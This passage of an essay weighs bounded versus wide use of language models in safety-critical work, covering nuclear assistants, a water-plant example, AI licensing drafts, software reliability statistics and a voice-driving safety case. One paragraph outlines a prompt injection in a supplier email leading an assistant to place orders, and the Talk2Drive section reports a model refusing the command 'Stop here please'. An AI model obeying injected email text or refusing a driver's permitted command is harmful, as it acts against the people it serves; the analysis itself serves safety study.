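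NIVA finds documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* explains that one part uses regulations, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The other searches records of past events at nuclear plants by meaning, so an engineer with a leaking valve can find a similar leak even if the old report uses different words. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the answers include citations staff can check. The industry tested NIVA for six months before the launch, and early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors.

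The limits on NIVA resemble those in the allied guidance. IEEE Spectrum reported that humans oversee NIVA and Nuclearn's models, which "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Austin (2026) described further controls in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a presentation to the US nuclear regulator. Users needed special permission and a login from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The organisations that supplied documents kept control of their own data, and a committee of operators and industry groups oversaw the project. Austin also labelled every screenshot of the assistant's answers as unverified.

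A project in Wyoming limits what a language model does rather than what it reads. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Wyoming and Idaho National Laboratory plan to use the model to help predict how heat moves through nuclear fuel. The model will link existing simulation programs, pass data between them and catch common errors. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, who leads the project, said it would not invent new physics or make decisions on its own. The physics comes from programs that scientists already trust, which removes one source of error. The model could still give a program the wrong input, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit where the program expects Celsius, so someone also has to check the inputs.

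Both designs are sensible, but there isn't much public evidence on either yet. The Wyoming model is still a plan, and the published accounts of NIVA's pilot don't include an error rate. The citations make errors easier to find, but they don't show how many readers follow them.

### A set of bounds for the water plant

A cautious owner could give the maintenance assistant the following limits. The numbers are illustrative, and a plant would set its own based on how much harm an error could do.

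| Bound | Starting limit | What enforces it | Evidence needed to widen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Finds pages in manuals and repair records for technicians; gives no advice during alarms | The software runs on workshop computers and is absent from the control room | To add drafting: engineers write 50 procedures as usual while the assistant drafts the same 50, and after review its drafts contain no more dangerous errors than theirs |
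| Data | Current manuals, repair records and copied pump readings; no network diagrams or control logic | A named engineer approves each document, and readings leave the control network by a one-way link | For each new collection: someone keeps it current, trial questions bring up the right version, and security staff accept the consequences of a theft |
| Authority | Prepares work orders for a technician to submit; cannot buy parts or change settings | The assistant's account lacks those permissions and cannot grant them to itself | To submit routine orders: six months in which technicians found no dangerous error in the prepared orders, and a tested way to cancel any order |
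| Accepted outputs | Shows the manual page with every pressure, dose or setting | A guard, a separate program, blocks any figure that does not appear on the cited page | To summarise several pages: experts compare a sample of summaries with the originals, including cases where two manuals conflict |
| Fallback | Technicians can do every job from paper manuals, and a supervisor can switch the assistant off | The crew works without the assistant one day a month | To hold fewer such days: crews keep finding the right pages and finishing jobs on time without it |

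Nothing in the last column would let the assistant set the chlorine dose or the alarm thresholds. Those are safety decisions, and the plant keeps the fixed limit on its dosing pump whatever else it permits. The fifty procedures in the drafting trial would reveal a common error but could easily miss a rare one, so an engineer would still sign every draft.

One bound is rarely enough. The guard, for example, can confirm that "7 bar" appears on the cited page, but not that the page describes the right pump. The data limit helps by keeping old manuals out of the store, and the displayed page gives the technician a chance to notice the wrong model number.

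The owner should loosen one limit at a time, because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the assistant may read suppliers' emails but can't submit anything. A prompt injection in an email might lead it to give a misleading answer, but couldn't make it place an order. Letting the assistant submit routine orders is also fairly safe if it reads only approved manuals. But if it can both read suppliers' emails and submit orders, a stranger might be able to order work at the plant by sending it an email.

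Rules for narrowing the model's use matter as much, and the owner should settle them before anything goes wrong. If a false pressure limit gets past the guard, the supervisor could turn off all answers that contain figures and leave the page search running, as Waymo stopped driving on freeways but kept its city service. To turn those answers back on, the plant would need evidence that it had fixed that fault, not just another month of correct answers about gaskets.

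### Whether the limits would last

Critics of bounded use doubt that the bounds will hold once people come to like the tool. In April 2025, The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) described Atomic Canyon's software at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as "for now" just a way to navigate technical reports and regulations. By August 2026, the company was offering to connect the same product line to a station's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. It was also developing a troubleshooting assistant, to be piloted later that year. Austin describes this tool as producing "AI-assisted plans for degraded components", which is closer to advising engineers than to finding documents.

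NIVA's published plan included troubleshooting months before the launch, so this is not quite scope creep. The project's overseers can still insist on evidence before they release the feature. But the milestones Austin presented are dates, with no error rate the assistant must achieve first, and the pilot's only stated purpose was to work out the cost of a full version. If the overseers have set a safety threshold, publishing it would answer much of the criticism.

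Some powerful people also want wider use. In 2024, an Idaho National Laboratory researcher told Reuters Events that AI might eventually control equipment directly, like a car's brakes, but that for now it only alerted operators, like a collision warning (*AI gains ground in nuclear industry*). 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reported that officials at a symposium in Vienna described a future in which AI designs, builds and runs nuclear plants. One of the speakers was Rian Bahran, a senior official at the US Department of Energy. A plant manager may find it hard to keep an assistant away from the controls if the government and the supplier both favour giving it access.

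Enforcing limits outside the model helps against this kind of pressure, because someone has to change a permission and the change leaves a record. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend access that expires when a job is finished, so people have to renew it deliberately. At the water plant, the assistant's permissions could lapse every six months unless the owner reviewed the evidence and signed again. Managers might start signing automatically, but an expiry date would still give a sceptical engineer a regular chance to object.

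Limits can also erode less visibly as staff come to rely on the assistant more, and permissions do not prevent this. In the first month, a technician opens the cited manual page for every answer. After a year of correct answers, he reads only the answer, and his colleagues in the control room have started phoning him during alarms to ask what the assistant's answer is. The assistant now advises operators in an emergency, although nobody has changed a setting. The plant could detect some of this by counting how often technicians open the cited page and by reading the log of questions asked during alarms. It would then have to act on the findings, perhaps by making the assistant unavailable during alarms.

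### What tight limits cost

The opposite complaint is that limits this strict leave models with little value. The consultancy ScottMadden has tracked more than 60 AI deployments in American nuclear plants and found that roughly 60% were in active use but had no quantified operating benefit. Engineers and managers report saving time, but few utilities can put a value on the time saved.

This doesn't show that limits are to blame, since a benefit that nobody has measured may still be large. A more serious problem for advocates of tight limits is that ScottMadden attributes the growth of some deployments and the stalling of others to integration with trusted plant data and existing systems, which a strict data limit prevents. However, a plant can give an assistant access to more data without letting it take more actions. If the assistant could search every repair record but a technician still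 had to submit each work order, the plant would gain much of the integration with little extra physical risk, though a thief could steal more data.

Much nuclear work also suits a tightly limited tool. Plants document everything from a crack in the sidewalk to a fault in the reactor, and much of the effort goes into finding out how similar problems were solved before. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Atomic Canyon's chief executive said the aim was to help workers do more, not to replace them. An Idaho National Laboratory scientist interviewed by Cowboy State Daily estimated that even in drafting safety documents, AI gets "between 70 and 90% of the way there", with the expert responsible for examining the result. That is one user's impression, but it suggests that people can save time without giving up control.

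For agents, the time spent on review depends heavily on which actions the owner requires a person to approve. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a week, ten of them are hard to undo, and each approval takes three minutes. Approving everything would take ten hours, which might well cancel out the time the agent saves. Approving only the ten would take half an hour, and the reviewer would probably read them more carefully. The time saving disappears if the owner can't identify those ten in advance.

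Some of the harm from limiting a model is harder to see because it consists of accidents that wider use would have prevented. An assistant in the control room might give bad advice during one alarm and catch an operator's mistake during five others. Keeping it out would then make the plant more dangerous, and no incident report would mention the assistant. If California had kept Waymo off every road until its cars could handle freeway construction, the state would have avoided November's trouble but probably had more injuries on its city streets. A plant owner can test for the same effect at low risk by having real operators respond to rehearsed alarms in a simulator, with and without the assistant, and counting the mistakes.

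## The case for wide use guided by measured results

Advocates of wide use would extend that kind of simulator trial to other tasks, and restrict a language model only where it does worse than existing practice. People also write faulty safety documents, overlook flaws in code and misread alarms, so on this view a model's mistakes justify excluding it only if they are more frequent or more harmful than people's. If a water plant bans the model from drafting procedures, an engineer who is tired from writing many others may have to draft them instead.

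Laura de Sousa Oliveira, who leads the Wyoming project on nuclear fuel, described a small version of this approach to Cowboy State Daily in October 2026. Her group tests its AI tools on calculations whose answers it already knows. She began to trust a tool when it reached the same results as her students, but faster. Most people who use language models don't have known answers to check against, which makes the comparison much harder.

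### What delay costs

Advocates also count the harm caused by slow work. Sinha Roy and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent over 250,000 staff hours, about a year's work for 140 people, reviewing an application from the reactor company NuScale. The review covered about two million pages. If a new reactor would replace a coal plant, each year of delay means another year of coal smoke. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that nuclear power causes fewer deaths per megawatt hour than any other source.

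Harter also argues that speed can make a plant safer, because engineers who spend less time drafting documents have more time to develop and test safety measures. This is the most attractive version of the argument, but it depends on managers using the time that way, and a manager who has promised investors an earlier opening date will be tempted to use it to finish sooner. Samantha Fowler, a Wyoming resident who researches nuclear projects, told the same newspaper that she expects speed to take priority over strict oversight.

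Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, claims that an AI-based process could cut the time for a nuclear review by 65% and the labour by up to 77%. Dave then extends this to all US regulatory paperwork, which costs an estimated $426.5 billion a year, and projects savings approaching 1% of US GDP. Savings that large would require cutting the cost of paperwork by roughly two-thirds, in fields that have little in common with reactor licensing.

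Also, faster drafting shortens a project only if other people are waiting for the draft. If the regulator's reviewers are the bottleneck, an applicant who produces chapters in a day may just lengthen the reviewers' queue.

### The Energy Department's demonstration

In March 2026, the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool had turned a safety analysis into part of a reactor licence application. The tool generated 208 pages in one day, a job that typically takes a team four to six weeks. The department worked with Microsoft, two national laboratories and Everstar, which makes the tool.

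The main input was a preliminary safety analysis for a hypothetical high-temperature gas reactor. The department requires such an analysis before it authorises a demonstration reactor. A commercial reactor instead needs a licence from the NRC, which requires the material in a different form. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) identifies the output as chapter 5 of an application. The tool could also draw on safety analyses for the Idaho site and a test facility there, federal regulations, and the NRC's document database. Experts wrote the source analyses, as well as instructions for the tool to cite its sources and check its work.

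Much of the hard thinking was therefore complete before the tool started. This partly answers the critics at the AI Now Institute, who fear that operators will hand over work they need to do to understand a plant. Idaho National Laboratory similarly says that another tool, which it developed with Microsoft, performs no analysis and only assembles documents for people to verify. But because so much of the thinking was already done, the demonstration is weak evidence about writing a safety analysis from scratch.

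The department said that an expert evaluated the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure, and that the output showed "quality, rigor, and depth". Everstar (2026) referred to "expert reviewers" in its press release, but the department and Nuclear News mention only one. The expert judged the document to be about what one would expect of a "Revision 0", a first version that engineers expect to correct. This is a good result for a day's work, but the document would need a fair amount of further work before an operator could submit it as a chapter.

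The department's spokesperson told Nuclear News that the tool needed to get better at telling a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. At the water plant, for example, pump 3 might normally run at between 3 and 5 bar and have a limit of 7. If a procedure gave the normal range as "up to 7 bar", the crew could run the pump with no margin. Because the number does appear in the manual, a citation would not expose the mistake unless the reader knew what the number meant.

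The department did not report how many errors the expert missed, how long the review took or how a human draft of the same chapter would have scored. It was still developing a rubric for grading the tool. The missing review time probably matters least. At 15 minutes a page, checking 208 pages would take 52 hours, so one reviewer would finish in a week and a half and the team would still save a lot of time. The missing comparison with a human draft matters more, because "four to six weeks" is a typical figure for people, who may spend part of that time finding problems in the source documents, although the department says the tool also flagged missing and incomplete information.

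### How models compare with human authors

The announcement adds that AI could cut both drafting time and regulatory review time by as much as 50%. That figure is a projection from Sinha Roy and colleagues' plan for testing such tools. The plan is a good one. A model would write a safety analysis for a test facility that already has an approved, human-written analysis. Experts who had no part in the original would score the model's version against it on accuracy, completeness and time. Department staff would then do a mock review of a second version, written to a different template, using the criteria they apply to real submissions.

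The case study that followed did not include this comparison. Sinha Roy and colleagues used a new template, while the approved analysis followed an older one with a quite different structure. The experts therefore had no human benchmark, and nobody timed the work to check their estimate of a 50% time saving. They also found serious errors in the draft. It gave the reactor a thermal power of 600 megawatts, though the facility can host at most 20, and it described emergency cooling systems that belong to other kinds of reactor.

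Advocates can point out that the tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers also tested newer models on one section. The source document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. GPT-4o wrote 10,500, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave the correct figure. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 5. An organisation that based its policy on GPT-4o's mistakes would be restricting a model it could replace.

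GPT-5.2 also earned full marks for factual correctness in a section that never mentioned the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. It lost points on another criterion, but a reader who saw only the accuracy score would not suspect such a large omission.

A fair comparison would count residual errors, the ones that remain after all checks. If a draft contains $D$ errors and reviewers catch a share $c$ of them, the number left is

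$$R = D(1-c)$$

Suppose that engineers make 20 errors in a draft and reviewers catch 80% of them, leaving four. If a model makes only 12 errors, equally good review would leave two or three. But if the model's errors are harder to spot and reviewers catch only 60%, about five remain. In this example, the model's draft is safer only if reviewers catch more than two-thirds of its errors. Studies that count mistakes in drafts don't measure what share of them reviewers catch.

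Harter's estimate that AI gets the work 70 to 90% of the way there has a similar gap. He has spent four years building reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate a reactor project in Wyoming, so his opinion deserves some weight. But a document that is 80% finished may still need more than 20% of the effort, because the remaining part may contain the most difficult judgements. Harter still wants an expert to check the output. Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, likewise said that experts there are "always validating, always looking at the outputs". None of these supporters of the technology proposes removing the reviewer.

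### Attackers who use the same models

Abstaining from AI has a more obvious downside in cyber security than in writing safety cases, because a defender who gives up AI may face an attacker who still uses it. The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, warns that criminals and hostile states use AI to find weaknesses faster and to exploit them sooner after discovery. AI also lets less skilled attackers do work that once required a specialist. The agency concludes that organisations that do not improve their defences will remain vulnerable.

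The best recent example involves PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers published fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a web server without a password. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) traces the flaws to PHP's clean-up routine, which starts as soon as PHP runs out of memory, even if PHP is halfway through building a piece of data. The routine treats the half-built data as complete, and an attacker who sends the right content can exploit the leftover bytes to run commands.

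People had missed several chances to deal with this. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, researchers raised the possibility of such attacks in 2004 but could not produce one that worked. According to @IT's Japanese report *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026), a developer noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024 while fixing faults from a security audit. Nobody had found a practical way to exploit it, and the proposed repairs threatened to break existing software, so the work stalled. On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The developers then made the repair their top priority.

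People and models did this work together. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), a security consultant says that Calif's researchers used an AI model but that a human decided where to look. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that another company, Wiz, used models from Google and OpenAI to study the failures, refine the attacks and test the patches. Still, people had suspected a problem like this for 22 years, and they used AI to turn that suspicion into an attack too serious to ignore.

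Attackers learned of the flaws soon after defenders did, or possibly before. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reported that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempted attacks about four days before the public announcement, and that attempts rose into the millions soon after it. Amazon could not tell how the early attackers knew about the flaws. If defenders had refused to use AI, they might have discovered the flaws only after a break-in.

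Finding the flaws was only part of the difficulty. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. From July 2026 its security team published 15 flaws and had to work through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The foundation admitted to a "structural failure" in its handling of the original problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). AI-assisted reports take little effort to produce, and they could make that failure worse unless someone pays for people to check reports and repair flaws. The Australian guidance also says that finding vulnerabilities does not by itself improve security.

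The damage was also smaller than many feared. By mid-November, ITPro had reports of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the attack is hard to carry out on a live system. More may surface later.

The web page that displays a water plant's pump readings may run an old version of PHP that nobody remembers installing. A model could help the plant's owner find forgotten devices and decide which to patch first, without having any control over the pumps. The Australian guidance lists both uses, but it also warns that a badly governed AI system gives attackers a new way in.

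So the security argument is very persuasive for using models in defence but has little bearing on their use elsewhere. Bug hunting also suits models unusually well because a researcher can check whether a claimed attack works by running it on a test server, which an engineer can't do with a claim about a rare reactor accident.

### The pace of improvement

Advocates add that any fixed limit will soon be out of date. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how well AI agents do real freelance projects. An agent passes a project if its work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time passed 2.5%. By November 2026, the leading score was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the other three models with scores in its table passed between 17.9% and 21.3%. A manager who rightly banned an agent in late 2025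 after trying it and finding it useless would have had a badly outdated policy a year later.

Programming shows a similar trend. FrontierCode, a test from the coding company Cognition, measures whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept a model's change to it. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, experienced developers built the tasks from their own projects and spent more than 40 hours on each. Graders check whether the code works, its style, and whether the change stays within its scope. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November. Because the two versions of the test differ, the rise from 29.3% to 49.1% is only a rough guide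 to progress.

Even the leading model fails more than half the tasks in each test, but it can still be useful to someone who can recognise bad results and discard them. The pass rate doesn't show how serious the failures are. Suppose that two models each write 100 changes to the program that controls pump 3, and that maintainers accept 49 from each. The first model's 51 failures are untidy code, but one of the second model's turns off the high-pressure alarm under a rare combination of readings. The two models get the same score, and the second might score higher if the maintainers overlook that fault.

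### Averages and worst cases

The most serious objection to relying on measured results is that a rising average is little evidence about rare disasters, which matter most in a chlorine plant or a reactor. A new model could halve the number of errors in maintenance procedures and still introduce a kind of error that nobody has seen before.

Advocates reply that the same is true of people. Operators don't know how often their engineers make catastrophic mistakes, but they let them work and use reviews and protective devices to limit the damage. The PHP developers' decision to put off a repair was a human error that could have had enormous consequences, and no test of their average competence would have predicted it. A plant that keeps a model out is still exposed to the worst mistakes of its own people and procedures.

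They can also improve the measurements. An owner could record errors by severity, so that one disabled alarm outweighs a hundred untidy comments, and could start with tasks where a bad outcome is reversible. The Australian guidance recommends part of this for security tools. It warns that vendors' claims and demonstrations are not enough and tells organisations to test each tool in their own environment, including with noisy data and malicious activity. It also tells them to review a tool's role if its outputs become unreliable. Better record-keeping will not solve the statistical problem of whether such testing could reveal a one-in-a-million failure.

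The comparison with people is also misleading when many sites use the same model. If 40 water plants each have a 1% chance per year of a serious dosing error, and the errors are independent, as they might be with separate crews, the expected number of errors is 0.4 a year, and the chance that all 40 plants have one in the same year is practically zero. If the plants all rely on one model, with a 1% chance per year of a flaw that causes an error at all 40, the expected number is still 0.4, but all the errors would happen in the same year. A study of average error rates would find no difference between these two situations.

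Advocates fairly reply that shared flaws are nothing new, since most of the world's websites already depended on PHP, and that one correction can repair a shared flaw on every site, whereas forty crews would each have to learn the lesson separately. But a correction helps only the sites that install it, and when the PHP fixes came out, nearly 73% of installations were running versions that the developers no longer supported.

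## Whether testing can show that errors are rare enough

Suppose the owner of the water plant will rely on the maintenance assistant only if it gives a dangerous answer less than once in 10,000 questions. Engineers ask it many questions, check every answer and find no dangerous errors. Whether the owner should believe that the assistant meets this requirement depends on how many questions the engineers asked.

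### The arithmetic of failure-free tests

Let $p$ be the chance that the assistant fails on any one question. It passes one question with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent questions in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A bad assistant can pass a short test by luck. To hold that chance to 5%, the engineers need

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

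The last step works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. An assistant that fails at rate $p$ or worse would pass such a test at most one time in 20, which statisticians call 95% confidence.

For a rate of one in 10,000, $n$ is about 30,000. The plant's six technicians ask perhaps 10,000 questions a year, so the test would take three years of ordinary use, with an expert checking every answer and finding no dangerous errors. A test that allows for one error needs about $4.7/p$ questions, or 47,000 for the same rate. Even if all fifty drafts in the proposed trial of maintenance procedures were flawless, the owner could conclude only that fewer than about 6% of the assistant's procedures are dangerous.

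Engineers usually measure the failure rate of continuous control systems per hour. Showing that a controller has less than one dangerous failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without such a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine.

### Safety integrity levels

These rates come from standards such as IEC 61508, the main international standard for the functional safety of electronic control and protection systems. It sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. It has one scale for functions that act only when something goes wrong and another for functions that act often or all the time. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs defines the first kind as functions called on at most once a year. The fixed limit on the plant's dosing pump belongs on the first scale, and the automatic chlorine controller on the second.

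An annex to the standard lists how much failure-free history existing software needs to qualify for each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the list. At 95% confidence, the listed amounts follow the $3/p$ rule, applied to the strict end of each band.

| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
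|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 3 million (342 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 30 million (3,420 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 300 million (34,200 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 3 billion (342,000 years) |

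An assistant that only finds manual pages is not a safety function, so it needs no level. The table becomes relevant if someone proposes using a model as a protective device.

Computer scientists knew long before language models that testing cannot confirm the lowest failure rates in the table. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used an aviation target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy of software that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Daniels and Tudor cite Littlewood and Strigini (1993) as acknowledging that nobody can confirm reliability this high quantitatively.

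Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli describe a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Language models benefit from one exception. When real inputs arrive slowly but testers can supply them quickly, a short test can cover years of use. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, 16 days of testing could show that software meets the aviation target if it receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. The assistant's 30,000 questions might take a day to run. But, as Butler and Finelli warn, somebody has to decide whether each answer is right. At five minutes an answer, this would take one expert 2,500 hours, well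 over a year's work. A supplier with hundreds of customers could pay for this, but a plant with six technicians probably couldn't.

### Why the formula flatters a language model

The $3/p$ rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions are questionable for language models.

If the engineers write 300 questions and ask each one 100 times, they collect 30,000 answers. But an assistant that misreads one manual page will probably misread it on most of the 100 tries. The repeats reveal random slips but provide little evidence about questions nobody wrote, so even if every answer is correct, the engineers can only claim an error rate nearer to one in 100 than one in 10,000. Small changes of wording matter too, because a model that answers "What is the limit for pump 3?" correctly may fail when a technician asks how hard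 he can push the pump.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured both kinds of inconsistency. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. In one question, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When scored on consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%.

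Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The exam also doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday work, because its makers kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, and if such a failure would look absurd. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models made significant progress on the exam over six months. Still, a perfect score on all 544 questions would show only that the error rate is below about one in 180, even if every variant counted as a separate test.

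A plant's owner can learn more from the kind of mistake than from the score. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of vision, eight models tried each of 2,876 items three times. None of them ever solved 461 of the items, so asking again or switching to another of the models would not have helped with those. The owner should therefore test an assistant that reads photographs of pressure gauges separately from one that reads the text of manuals.

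Even a large and varied set of questions can leave out what matters most. If engineers draw 30,000 questions from last year's log, none will be about the pump they install next spring or the flood that arrives in autumn. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then failed on 29 February 2020. They also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which crashed because its makers had reused software from Ariane 4 under different conditions. Dangerous situations at a well-run plant are rare, so a sample of ordinary questions will contain few of them.

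A plant has the least control over the assumption that the system stays the same. According to Daniels and Tudor, any change to software restarts the count unless engineers can justify keeping the old results. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can alter the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without telling the plant. Even an announced upgrade can make some behaviour worse. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that OpenAI's November 2026 model solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wants, a weakness he thought models no longer had. That is one commentator's opinion, but it shows why a plant cannot assume that a newer model passes every test its predecessor passed.

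The plant could avoid unannounced changes by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers and never updating it. But it would then miss later improvements, and few people would still want the model by the time it was certified after a three-year test.

Daniels and Tudor would reject much of this exercise. They argue that software does not wear out as a pump does, so its past record is a poor guide to its future. One of their examples is a program with a counter that works 65,535 times and then fails. The aviation software standard DO-178C also casts doubt on failure rates for software, while IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing. The objection is weaker for a language model answering separate questions, because the model chooses its words partly at random and does not count its past uses. The objection applies again to an agent that keeps notes from one job to the next,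 because an early mistake in the notes can cause a failure months later.

### Accuracy and dangerous errors

Thirty thousand tests must also measure the right kind of error. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. One radiologist labelled each wrong option by what might happen if a doctor acted on it, and a second labelled them all without seeing the first set of labels. An answer counted as a *high-risk error* if the model chose a wrong option that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement.

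Wind and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how consistently it answered the same question when asked repeatedly. A model scored 1 if it chose the same option every time, even if that option was wrong, and scored lower the more its answers varied. They counted an answer as *dangerous overconfidence* when it was wrong and risky and the model's confidence was at least 0.80.

Each of the 34 models answered under six conditions, which differed in what the model received along with the question. The figures are percentages of all questions, averaged over the models.

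| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |
| Text from a single search | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| A clinician's explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| A clinician's explanation | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

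Replacing a single search with a multi-step one raised accuracy by two percentage points, but it also raised high-risk errors slightly and dangerous overconfidence by more than two points. A hospital that chose between the two systems by accuracy would therefore have picked the more dangerous one. Accuracy was also a poor guide to the effect of the distracting sentence, which lowered accuracy by less than two points but raised high-risk errors by about a third.

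A difference of two points is only about four questions out of 200, so the ranking of search methods might not hold elsewhere. Accuracy and safety also moved together in the largest comparison, where a clinician's explanation greatly improved both. But the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote those explanations, so no hospital could expect results that good. All 34 models had downloadable weights, and the best closed models might do better. The divergence between accuracy and safety is still a good reason for a chlorine plant to record errors by severity, as suggested earlier.

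The results on confidence are more troubling because they weaken the safeguard described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. In the radiology study, about two-thirds of the high-risk errors on questions asked alone were stable (0.80 or above), so many would pass this check. Average confidence was 95% on correct answers and 88% on high-risk errors. In a separate trial with eight of the models, taking a majority vote among repeated answers changed every average by less than one point.

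Using several models helped little. Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three, and all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of the questions when given no other text. The errors clustered on particular questions. All 34 models got one of them wrong, and 33 chose an option that could harm the patient. Conventional software has the same weakness. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Combining three models that each err once in 1,000 questions therefore does not produce a system that errs once in a billion.

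### A safety argument for driving by voice

A safety case has to connect test results to a claim about a particular system. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets a driver control a car by speaking. One program transcribes the speech, a language model chooses a command and a script carries it out.

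Their top claim was that the voice-controlled feature is acceptably safe within a given vehicle. They then examined one hazard, steering too late, which could happen because the model does something other than what the driver intends or takes too long. To address the first cause, a carmaker would need evidence that it had chosen a suitable model, tested it properly and added a monitor to catch bad commands.

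Feakins and colleagues spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four models. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system's default model, replied that it could not assist. In another run, the transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane" came out blank, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left anyway. The argument therefore failed to support its claim about testing. It also failed to support its use of a monitor, because it was unclear how one would work. A monitor that checks only whether a command is valid would accept the wrong lane change, since moving left is a normal driving maneuver.

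The branch about delay also failed. The system once took 105 seconds to turn speech into an action with Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It averaged about three seconds with GPT-5.2, long enough for a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour to cover 86 metres.

The models are now old, and Feakins and colleagues present the failures as proof that such failures are possible, not as an estimate of their frequency. Thirty commands are enough for that purpose, because small tests are much better at finding reasons to reject a system than at justifying its approval. A single failure to stop disproves the claim that the car always stops when told to, whereas thirty flawless commands would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 10%.

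Some of the problems look fixable. A separate brake pedal can work without the model, a timer could discard any command that arrives late, and smaller models may respond fast enough. The gap in testing is harder to close, because the carmaker controls neither the model's training data nor its design and would have to repeat its tests for each new version of the model.

### Whether people meet the same standard

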